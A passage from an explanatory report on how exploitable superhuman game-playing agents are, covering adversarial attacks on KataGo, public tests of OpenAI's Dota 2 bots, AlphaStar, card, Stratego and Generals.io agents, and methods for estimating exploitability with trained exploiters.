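| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
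| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the training started from. Tseng and colleagues also raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the original cyclic adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

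#### Training on attack positions

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on attack positions for a year. A new cyclic adversary still won most of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the attack on the May 2024 network won more than half of its games even when that network used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that these networks are superhuman at 64 visits.

The gift attack instead exploits the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could then take one back. But the adversary has arranged the position so that recapturing would break the rule. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives, and KataGo loses the game. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. With many more than 1,000 visits, KataGo usually detects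 the danger in time.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. But it took only 293 more GPU-days to train the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network to use the larger-ring attack, and it then won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits. The old adversaries' low win rates were therefore a poor guide to how well a new one would do.

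Pelrine copied this attack as well. On his third attempt, he beat the December 2023 network while it used 4,096 visits. The earlier cyclic attack on that network was harder to imitate and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim to resist the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the new victim. They repeated this nine times, starting from the 2022 KataGo network. In each defence round, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength.

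With at least 16 visits, each new victim usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the final victim, even at 4,096 visits, lost most of its games to the ninth adversary, which had trained against it at no more than 512 visits. The adversary kept using rings of stones but varied their size, their position and the small group inside them. These variations make hardly any difference to a person defending against the attack, but a victim that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

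The ninth adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, so search had not solved the problem. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% at the same number of visits, but an attack can fail simply because the adversary's training got stuck. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

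The defence made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points below the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games. A rating based on such games would therefore rank the original higher, even though it loses almost every game to the first cyclic adversary, which the final victim usually beats.

#### A different kind of network

The attacked programs probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board through many small, overlapping neighbourhoods. Such a network might have trouble recognising that a large ring of stones is connected all the way round. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

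At 65,536 visits, this program was estimated to play at about the level of the best humans. It reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine could also beat the program, and found this attack the easiest of those he tried on the defended programs.

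The compute share of 467% looks very different from the others. Most of it comes from training the original adversary, which took about four times as much computation as training the new program. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the new program. The attack therefore required a lot of computation relative to its target, but it shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

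When the team compared versions of the program from different stages of its training, the later ones were stronger players but lost more often to the original cyclic adversary. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network they trained for comparison.

#### How much the defences helped

Defending against a known adversary took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the victims needed 282 GPU-days of training, while the adversaries needed 5,114. The defences also increased the compute needed for new attacks. The original adversary reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that their retrained adversary might need around 10,000 GPU-days to pass 90% against the May 2023 network.

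Much more training of this kind might therefore make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, so that a victim could learn from a wider range. They also propose training against a population of strategies, or aiming more directly at an equilibrium, but did not test either approach in Go.

### KataGo since 2024

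Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because their software did not support it. KataGo has continued to improve since then. According to the project's website, outside contributors supplied strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project began using the April network for self-play.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on the 2026 networks or a test of how well they resist known attacks. Their ratings don't measure this resistance, because they come from about two million games in which KataGo networks played only each other, which may also inflate the ratings slightly, according to the project's website. The project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them was trained specifically to beat KataGo.

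## Did champion agents in video games and card games show the same gap?

Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training programs to look for them. Champion agents in video games have mostly faced only people, although some developers invited the public to beat their agents by any means. OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot lost to odd tactics the same night it beat a former world champion, and trained exploiters win about 90% of their games against a card-playing agent that had won its competition. The newest agents with superhuman records have no known weakness of this kind, but their developers have not reported testing them against a trained exploiter.

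### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, though some tournaments also include one-on-one matches. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), its bot beat the world's top professionals one-on-one under standard tournament rules.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that successive versions of the bot won 26 of 27 games in the main matches against six current or former professionals over five days in August 2017. Arteezy, a top professional, lost 10–0. The next day Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to a newer version and called it unbeatable. But he won two of three games against the version that had beaten Arteezy.

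The bot's only loss in the main matches was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into fights that it would normally have won, then healed himself. During training, the bots could buy only item combinations from a list of a few dozen, and none included an early magic wand. The bot was good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with this item. OpenAI then added the item to the list.

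The public then got its turn at The International, Dota 2's world championship. Players there tried to beat the bot by any means possible and played over 1,000 games. The organisers offered prizes to the first 50 people who succeeded, and htxt.co.za reports that all 50 were gone before the night was over. OpenAI sorted the successful tactics into three types:

- Some players ignored the fight and provoked the bot's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that normally march towards the enemy base. Dozens of creeps ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its undefended tower.
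- Others bought two cheap items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used this advantage to kill the bot's hero early, then had to kill it once more.
- A few very skilled players landed several difficult attacks in the first moments of the game and killed the bot's hero before it could gain strength.

The players who used the third tactic were rated 6,000 to 7,000. That put them far above most players, since 58% of all players are rated below 3,000, but well below Arteezy, who was rated about 10,000 and had lost ten games in a row.

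OpenAI doesn't say how many games each tactic won, so these results don't measure the bot's exploitability. In a symmetric game, an opponent must win more than half of the decisive games to prove that an agent is exploitable. The creep tactic probably meets this standard because it relies on a repeatable mistake rather than luck, but nobody published its win rate.

The developers' own rating rose steadily throughout training, but it could hardly have revealed the problem. They calculated it from games between versions of the bot, and none of those versions had an incentive to run around the map with a crowd of creeps.

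### OpenAI Five and its four-day public test

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers tried to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. It played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older versions, and the developers randomised the heroes and the items those heroes bought. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items.

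An earlier version of OpenAI Five had beaten good professionals in private but lost its public matches in 2018. In April 2019, the final version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) announced that anyone could play against it from 18 to 21 April. The company knew that clever strategies would beat its one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether they would also beat OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues give the same reason, and add that winning one match against champions does not prove that a program can handle everything the human community might try.

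In this event, called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 (99.4%). Opponents abandoned 3,140 games, often because they were losing, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%).

Most teams had little opportunity to learn, since they played an average of 2.3 games each. GamesBeat reports that humans took 459 games to win one. The first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

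The 42 human wins were spread unevenly. Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams won at least once, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 games. The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. Engadget also mentions three other teams that won three games in a row, but this doesn't fit the other figures because it would require at least 10 + 3 × 3 + 25 = 44 wins.

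The team with 10 wins probably didn't get them just by playing a lot. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once. If this figure pools all their games, the 29 teams played about 175 games in total, and the team with 10 wins played at most about 150 of them. At the overall human win rate of 0.6%, a team would expect less than one win in 150 games. This team must have been much better than the average opponent or found a tactic that worked repeatedly, but without its number of losses, we can't tell whether it won more than half of its games.

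The Arena is better evidence about exploitability than a match against champions, because thousands of teams knew they were playing a program and could try strange tactics on it. The public found several ways to beat the one-on-one bot in a single evening, but found nothing comparable against OpenAI Five in four days. OpenAI Five was therefore probably harder for people to exploit, though the Arena did not test it against an adversary trained to exploit it.

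### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes these matches and a later exhibition game that MaNa won.

Several different agents produced AlphaStar's 10–0 record. DeepMind trained a league of agents, calculated an equilibrium mixture of them and drew agents from the mixture without repeating any. MaNa therefore met a new opponent in every game, so noticing a weakness in one agent might not have helped him against the next. DeepMind called this mixture the least exploitable set of agents, but that is true only of restricted exploitability, which considers only strategies already in the league.

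For the exhibition, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera around the map as humans do, whereas the earlier agents could see all visible units at once. After only seven days of training, the new agent had a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale, well above either professional. It relied on large numbers of one unit, the Stalker. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on an esports website, reports that MaNa scouted carefully and built a strong army of Immortals, a unit that does well against Stalkers. DeepMind later used these two units and a third to illustrate rock-paper-scissors cycles in StarCraft.

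One game is not enough to tell how often MaNa's plan would have worked. The camera and short training also make the loss weak evidence about the ten earlier agents. Still, the game illustrates how an opponent can benefit from knowing what kind of army an agent prefers.

#### Exploiters in the training league

In a second post, from October, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how exploiters became a regular part of training for the final version. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, and the team found that even training against a mixture of all past strategies did not produce strong enough agents. It therefore gave the agents in the training league different goals. The main agents tried to beat all the others. Some exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. By playing against these exploiters, the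 main agents learned to resist them.

But the main agents learn to resist only the attacks that the exploiters find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later study, gave exploiters particular goals and found that they became much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. AlphaStar's exploiters had therefore probably missed some weaknesses.

#### What the Grandmaster rank measured

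The final version of AlphaStar played StarCraft II anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This ranking reflects its average performance against opponents the server selected. Some human players still ranked above it, so the result falls short of superhuman play. Because AlphaStar was anonymous, its opponents had little reason to look for mistakes that only a program would make, and they could not arrange repeated games to practise against it.

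Some Grandmaster players still beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds armed towers near the opponent's base at the start of the game. DeepMind had noted that such rushes were popular early in the January league's training and later disappeared. If the same happened in the later league, the final agents had little recent practice against them. MaNa also said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

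Neither of DeepMind's posts gives a win rate for a new exploiter trained against a frozen copy of the final agents.

### A card champion against trained exploiters

Researchers have run this kind of test in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a 30-card deck from 120 randomly generated cards, then battles with it. ByteRL, a neural network that plays without search, won both tracks of the 2022 competition.

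Haluška and Schmid then trained a network to beat a frozen copy of ByteRL, and it won about 90% of its games. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated the attack and got almost the same result. The attacker's win rate passed 90% within 50 rounds of training, peaked at 97% and settled at 90.1%. If the players alternate who goes first, this gives a lower bound on ByteRL's exploitability of 0.901 − 0.099 = 0.80, close to the maximum of 1. The attacks covered only the battle phase, with a fixed pool of 32 decks, so they did not test ByteRL's skill at building decks.

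Rubin also built a rival to ByteRL. Its network learned by imitating the competition's runner-up. Before each turn, the agent samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards and searches for a plan that does well on average across them. This kind of search is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. In 10,000 official battles with identical decks, the new agent won 51.35% against ByteRL, a lead of only about 9 Elo points. Without search, the same network won 26.8%.

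Rubin then trained attackers against two versions of the search agent in the same way.

| Defender | Attacker's final win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 0.80 |
| Search agent, 16 sampled versions of the hidden cards | 61.9% | 0.24 |
| Search agent, 64 sampled versions | 69.3% | 0.39 |

Rubin concludes that closely matched agents can be 28 percentage points apart against a learned best response. The comparison uses the first search agent's attack result and its score of 50.5% against ByteRL. Elo ratings based on that match would be almost equal.

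The two results come from different settings, however. In the match that ended 50.5%, the search agent did not know which cards were in ByteRL's deck. During the attacks, it knew its opponent's full deck. With this knowledge, it scored 59.6% against ByteRL, so the agents were less evenly matched under the attack conditions than in the 50.5% match. Rubin warns against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

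The attack figures are still comparable with each other, and search clearly made this particular attack less effective. But the figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so the true values may differ by less. The version with 64 samples lost more often than the one with 16, which may only mean that its attacker's training went better. Both versions searched far less than the agent did in official battles, a stronger setting that Rubin did not attack.

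### Pokémon and fighting games

The same pattern appears in competitive Pokémon, where players each choose a team of creatures and both pick moves at the same time. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes agents trained first on human games and then further, including through self-play. The best agent won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships.

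The researchers then trained exploiters against the highest-rated agent in each of four settings, which differed in how many teams the agents had to handle. After 3 million training steps, every exploiter won about 100% of its games. Strong human players could also adapt and beat the agent if they played it enough times in a row. However, a few wins against an expert are a much weaker result than ByteRL's competition victory.

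Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar experiment with two-player fighting games such as Street Fighter. Ding compared five ways of training agents, selected the highest-rated agent from each, and trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of each selected agent. Results depend on whether the agent starts on the left or right of the screen, so each table entry gives results for both sides.

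| Training method | Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Two learners that train independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning much more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play, against all past versions equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Training against an equilibrium mixture of past versions | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
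| A league with exploiters, as in AlphaStar | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the independent learner, which gives it an expected score of 97% in a match between them. Yet exploiters beat the two agents almost equally often, 94% and 96% of the time. On the right side, the lowest-rated agent lost to its exploiter slightly less often than the league agent did, although the difference is within the margin of error.

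People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks, though Ding doesn't give a win rate for this tactic. The experiment shows that large differences in rating can coincide with very small differences in the worst case found. It doesn't show that a superhuman fighting-game agent would be as easy to exploit, because these agents were not champions, and the games' built-in computer opponents could beat most of them.

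### The latest superhuman claims

#### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games (84%) on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why these opponents made DeepNash look stronger than it was. Most good players had already left the site. Those who remained did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 (68%), and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

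Sokota and colleagues designed a more demanding test for their own program, Ataraxos. Over three weeks, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

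This series gave a top player a real chance to look for weaknesses, which DeepNash's anonymous games did not. But twenty games is very few when the pieces can be arranged in over 10^33 ways. Ataraxos also chooses its starting arrangement at random, so Niemeijer could not prepare for a particular one.

Niemeijer had more practice in Barrage, a version of the game with eight pieces per player. The program scored 55% in his first 50 games, which it played without search. It scored 67% in another 50 games with search, even though its style was similar and it chose its starting arrangements in the same way. Search made the program stronger, so the scores don't show how much he had learned, but he evidently had not found a tactic that reliably beat both versions.

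Exploitability appears to have been a practical concern during the development of Ataraxos. Its training includes a penalty that keeps its play varied, which the developers reduce over time. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but then became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit. They do not give exploitability figures for these versions or for the final one. In their evaluation, they report games against people and older programs, but none against an exploiter trained to beat Ataraxos.

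#### Generals.io

In the online game Generals.io, players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base while most of the map is hidden. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that played on the game's public leaderboard for two months. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%).

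The agent used the same trained network throughout, so a player who discovered a weakness could have exploited it repeatedly. The two highest-rated humans played it many times, including a few games after the two months. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18.

No opponent who played at least ten rated games during the two months had a winning record. The closest won 9 of 21, or 43%, but with so few games, that player's true win rate could be from about 22% to 66%. Mithraaaa's 256 games are better evidence that a top player with plenty of practice doesn't beat the agent by playing normally. Straka and colleagues base their claim of superhuman play on these matches and rankings, and they do not report an exploitability test.

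These published results report no exploit for either Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent, but they don't establish that either has low exploitability. The human opponents played at most a few hundred games each, and neither agent faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Both teams have released their code, which makes it practical for outsiders to train such an opponent. Ataraxos's networks cost less than $8,000 to train, and the Generals.io agent trained for a week on four graphics processors.

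## How can exploitability be tested when it cannot be computed?

Nobody can calculate an exact best response to Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent, but it is possible to train an opponent against a frozen copy of such an agent to look for a strong response. The frozen copy no longer learns, so its moves follow fixed probabilities, like dice rolls, and finding a best response becomes a single-player learning problem.

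### What a successful or failed attack proves

Whatever an exploiter earns above the value of the game is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Suppose a game has no draws and the players alternate who starts, so that its value is zero. An exploiter that wins a share w of its games then gives the bound

exploitability ≥ w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

If an exploiter wins 70% of its games, its opponent's exploitability is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. If it wins only 45%, the lower bound is −0.1, which is useless because exploitability is never negative.

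The lower bound holds even if the exploiter's developers studied the agent's network for a year, as long as the exploiter follows the rules when it plays. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The agent may have no serious weakness, or the exploiter may have trained too briefly, got stuck on a mediocre strategy or lacked an action it needed. Failed attacks therefore give no upper bound on exploitability, however many there are.

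A failed search for weaknesses is stronger evidence of low exploitability if the same method reliably finds weaknesses in agents whose exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues therefore checked their method on such agents before using it in Go.

### Approximate best response

In the final version of their paper, published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues call the method ISMCTS-BR. It combines a search with a neural network that learns from the results. In a card game, it works as follows:

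1. Like Local Best Response, the exploiter uses Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how likely each possible hand of the agent is.
2. It draws one hand according to these probabilities and plays the game forward in simulation. For its own moves, it balances promising options against ones it has rarely tried. For the agent's moves, it uses the agent's own strategy.
3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates how well the exploiter will do from there.
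4. After many simulations, the exploiter chooses its move based on how often the search tried each option.
5. The network then trains on the finished games. It learns to predict their results and to suggest the moves that the search preferred, so later searches start from better estimates.

Local Best Response looks only one action ahead and relies on a fixed assumption about how the rest of a poker hand will be played. A learned estimate of the remaining play can be used in other games too. In Go, the exploiter doesn't have to infer hidden information because both players see the whole board.

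The method needs access to the agent's move probabilities. If only the agent's moves are available, the exploiter can estimate the probabilities by asking for a move many times in the same situation, or train a network to imitate the agent. The bound remains valid with an imitation, though it will probably be weaker. The exploiter must also store a probability for every hidden possibility, which is easy for poker hands but not for the more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces in Stratego.

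#### Agents with known exploitability

Timbers and colleagues first ran the exploiter against players that chose their moves at random. In Leduc poker, it won 98% as much as an exact best response. In limit hold'em, it won 90% as much, while Local Best Response won about 65% as much.

The exploiter then played less trivial opponents, which had run ten rounds of a fast variant of CFR and were still exploitable. In seven small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and the chase game Scotland Yard, it found between 95% and 99.9% of the exact value.

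But the exploiter can miss part of the weakness of even a very simple opponent. Against a program that always raises in limit hold'em, it won only 89% of what a best response would win.

The exploiter's learning process also indicates how quickly an opponent would find an agent's weakness, whereas exploitability measures only how much the agent loses in the worst case. In Leduc poker, a program that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven rounds of the CFR variant has an exploitability of 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn how to beat the second.

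#### Slumbot

In no-limit hold'em, the exploiter won 1,259 mbb/h from a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, which is enough on its own to prove a serious weakness. However, Local Best Response had already won 4,020 mbb/h from the original program, using the same four actions but only checking or calling in the first two betting rounds. The new exploiter could have played this way but didn't learn to in training.

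The reconstruction may differ slightly from the original, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The method had found at least 95% of the exact value in small games, but it apparently missed more than two thirds of a known weakness in a large one.

#### AlphaZero in Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained two Go agents with the AlphaZero method. The agents differed in how their networks learned to judge positions, and the stronger one won 76.75% of its games against the other, a lead of 207 Elo points. Both used 800 simulations per move. To save computation, the exploiter predicted their replies from their networks alone, as the later attacks on KataGo did.

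At the end of training, the exploiter won about 20% of its games against the lower-rated agent and 40% against the higher-rated one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the higher-rated agent was more exploitable. The evidence is weak, because an exploiter that loses most of its games against both agents does not establish a lower bound above zero on the exploitability of either.

In later runs, the exploiter first played against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, which is almost no search, and then against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%, which gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.8 if the players alternate colours. The earlier runs had therefore missed a very large weakness, although they used the same learning method and kind of search.

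### Other ways to test an agent

The available tests differ mainly in how much access to the agent they need.

| Test | Access | Cost | How it can miss exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Move probabilities in every situation | About a minute for a well-optimised small game; out of reach for Go | It misses nothing, but covers only small games |
| Local Best Response | Move probabilities for every possible hand | Very low | It looks one action ahead and works only in poker |
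| Exploiter with search | A copy of the agent that the search can consult | About 130 specialised chips in the AlphaZero tests | Training gets stuck, or the exploiter predicts the agent's replies wrongly |
| Exploiter without search | A frozen agent to play against | From a small network to several times the agent's own training time | Training gets stuck, or the exploit needs precise planning |
| Open challenge to people | Games against the agent | Organisers' time and prize money | People play too few games or never try the right idea |

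#### Exact calculation in small games

Researchers often calculate exploitability in small games and evaluate agents through matches in larger ones. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact exploitability by traversing the whole game tree. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker but compares its agents for full Texas hold'em by their match results.

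Rudolph and colleagues argue that neither results in small games nor matches in large games are satisfactory evidence. In a game as small as Leduc poker, an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly, so it can learn nearly perfect probabilities for each of them. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Match results in large games can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and different research teams use different opponents.

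Researchers have made exact calculation of exploitability practical for five medium-sized games, which have between 236 million and 29 billion states. Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on an ordinary computer. For the games on three-by-three boards, their program splits the work among the 81 possible pairs of opening moves and processes them in parallel.

This made it possible to measure 7,000 training runs. Many researchers had believed that simple self-play methods fail in games with hidden information, partly because these methods had done poorly in matches. With careful tuning, they did at least as well as the more specialised methods in all five games.

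Exact tests can also show that a change made a program easier to exploit when match results would not. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes search programs that a language model wrote and improved. Adding a component that guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, probably because an opponent can bluff to mislead it. The same project ranked programs in more than 400 games by their results against each other, but those rankings would not have revealed this increase.

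If an agent searches during play, the search is part of its strategy. To calculate the exploitability of such an agent, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, 2026) ran the search at every decision in the game and combined the results into one complete strategy. They could do this for Leduc poker, Goofspiel with five cards and Battleship on a two-by-two board.

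Extra search made weak starting strategies less exploitable. But with the strongest starting strategies for Goofspiel and Leduc poker, a method designed to be safe seemed to increase exploitability slightly. Its safety guarantee applies only once the search has converged, and each search had limited time.

In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues had to rely on matches. Agents with extra search won more than 80% of their Battleship games against agents without it. In these matches, a search method with no safety guarantee often did better than the safe method, even though the safe method had reduced the exploitability of weak strategies most in the small games. The results come from different games, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer who saw only the matches might well choose the method without the guarantee.

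#### Trained exploiters

An exploiter that doesn't use search can learn by playing against the frozen agent and adjusting its strategy after wins and losses. It needs no access to the agent's network, so the test is practical for most games.

Even a perfect player cannot replace an exploiter as a test opponent, as the earlier Leduc poker example showed. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studies agents that learn by copying an expert in a game with about four trillion states. A program that solves the game is available as an opponent, but such an agent may play well in games that resemble the expert's and still play badly in unfamiliar positions. The researchers therefore built an opponent that looks for these positions.

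An exploiter trained with a little compute can reveal weaknesses that a match against humans misses, as it did for the liar's-poker agent Solly. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that Solly won 48 of 100 hands against elite players in a two-player game with three digits per hand, which is consistent with a true win rate between about 38% and 58%. A trained exploiter then won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly and earned about 0.12 units per hand, four standard errors above zero.

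The exploiter used a small network and trained for a million steps, whereas Solly had trained on billions of hands. A second exploiter, with layers four times as large, did no better, so the small network was probably large enough. But both exploiters used the same learning method, so they could have missed the same weakness.

Using different methods reduces this risk. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with very many agents, trains two exploiters, each with a different learning algorithm, and adds a third that looks one step ahead. It reports the best of the three results and still calls it a lower bound.

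A thorough test can take longer than training the agent. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training an agent for a multi-step game took less than 4 hours, but estimating its exploitability took up to 12 hours, and in some cases 24. This may be one reason developers often skip the test.

#### Open challenges to people

People can look for an agent's weaknesses without access to its code, and they can form a theory after one strange game. They also try moves that a learning program would soon abandon for usually losing. Visitors to a tournament found three kinds of winning tactics against OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot in a single evening.

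Human testers can play only a limited number of games. Someone who wins 60% of the time needs about 100 games before the result is two standard errors above an even score. In poker, someone with an exploit worth 100 mbb/h needs about 10,000 hands to reach the same significance.

People can also overlook an exploit for years, as Go players did with the cyclic attack on KataGo. An open challenge is therefore most useful alongside a trained exploiter. The challenge works best when players know the agent is fixed, can play it as often as they like and earn something for each win.

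### What a report on a milestone should state

A reader can judge an agent's worst case only if the developers describe how they looked for it. Five pieces of information matter most:

- **The pool.** The report should give the number of games and the result for each opponent. A total can hide one player who found a weakness and won repeatedly.
- **The opponents' chance to study the agent.** Readers need to know whether opponents saw earlier games, practised against a copy or trained a program against it. In Solly's two-player match, five experts played 20 hands each, which is hardly enough to notice a pattern.
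- **The exploiter's compute, as a share of the agent's.** A test that stops at 1% would probably have missed the cyclic attack on KataGo, which took several per cent of KataGo's training compute. Numbers of chips are not enough, because some chips are faster than others and training runs differ in length.
- **Search settings.** The agent should search as much during the test as it does in the match and in the version that people will use. Otherwise, the results apply to different strategies.
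- **Every exploiter run.** Developers should train several exploiters independently, report all the results and include failed runs in the total cost. Ding, for example, used three random seeds for each fighting-game agent.

When many exploiters are tested, the best result is partly luck, so the winning exploiter should play a new set of games for the final figure. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared training methods. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then repeated the best five with ten new random seeds.

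#### An invented example

Suppose a company calls its program for a two-player board game superhuman because it won 57 of 60 games against six champions. The game has no draws, and the players alternated who started. The full report adds these details:

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Pool | Six champions, ten games each |
| Chance to study | None; the champions had never seen the program play |
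| Exploiter compute | 20 GPU-days, or 1% of the 2,000 used to train the program |
| Search | 10,000 simulations per move in the match and the exploiter test; 100 in the public version |
| Exploiter runs | One, which won 3% of 1,000 games |

The match is good evidence that the program beats champions who have not prepared for it. But the company doesn't say who won the other three games. If one champion won the last three in a row, that player may have found a weakness in the program.

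The exploiter gives no lower bound above zero on exploitability. It trained against the full search from the start, and a similar approach failed against AlphaZero before the researchers tried training against weaker versions first. The company also hasn't tested the public version, which searches far less and may be easier to beat.

Now suppose the company trains five new exploiters for 200 GPU-days each, or 10% of the program's training compute per run. Each starts against a version of the program with little search, which is gradually increased to 10,000 simulations. They win 4%, 9%, 70%, 6% and 12% of their games. The third exploiter then plays 1,000 new games and wins 68%, so the lower bound on exploitability is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Allowing for chance, the bound could be from about 0.30 to 0.42.

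If the company had trained only one of these five exploiters, it would have had a four-in-five chance of missing the weakness. It would also have hidden the weakness by reporting only the average win rate, which was about 20%. Training all five took 1,000 GPU-days, half as much as training the program, and the report should state this total alongside the 10% for the successful run.

If all five runs had failed, the method's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. This bound would apply only to exploiters trained with the same method and budget.

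## Is exploitability the right standard for calling an agent strong?

Researchers who test agents with exploiters have described cases in which an agent's worst-case performance is a poor guide to its strength. Some of their objections apply only to certain kinds of games, and others have led to more informative measures.

### One losing line counts as much as resigning

Suppose perfect play in chess leads to a draw. A deterministic program always makes the same move in the same position, so with each colour, a best response either beats it every time or never does. Averaged over both colours, the program's exploitability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A program that resigns on its first move has an exploitability of 1, as does one that beats every grandmaster but loses to one obscure sequence of moves with each colour.

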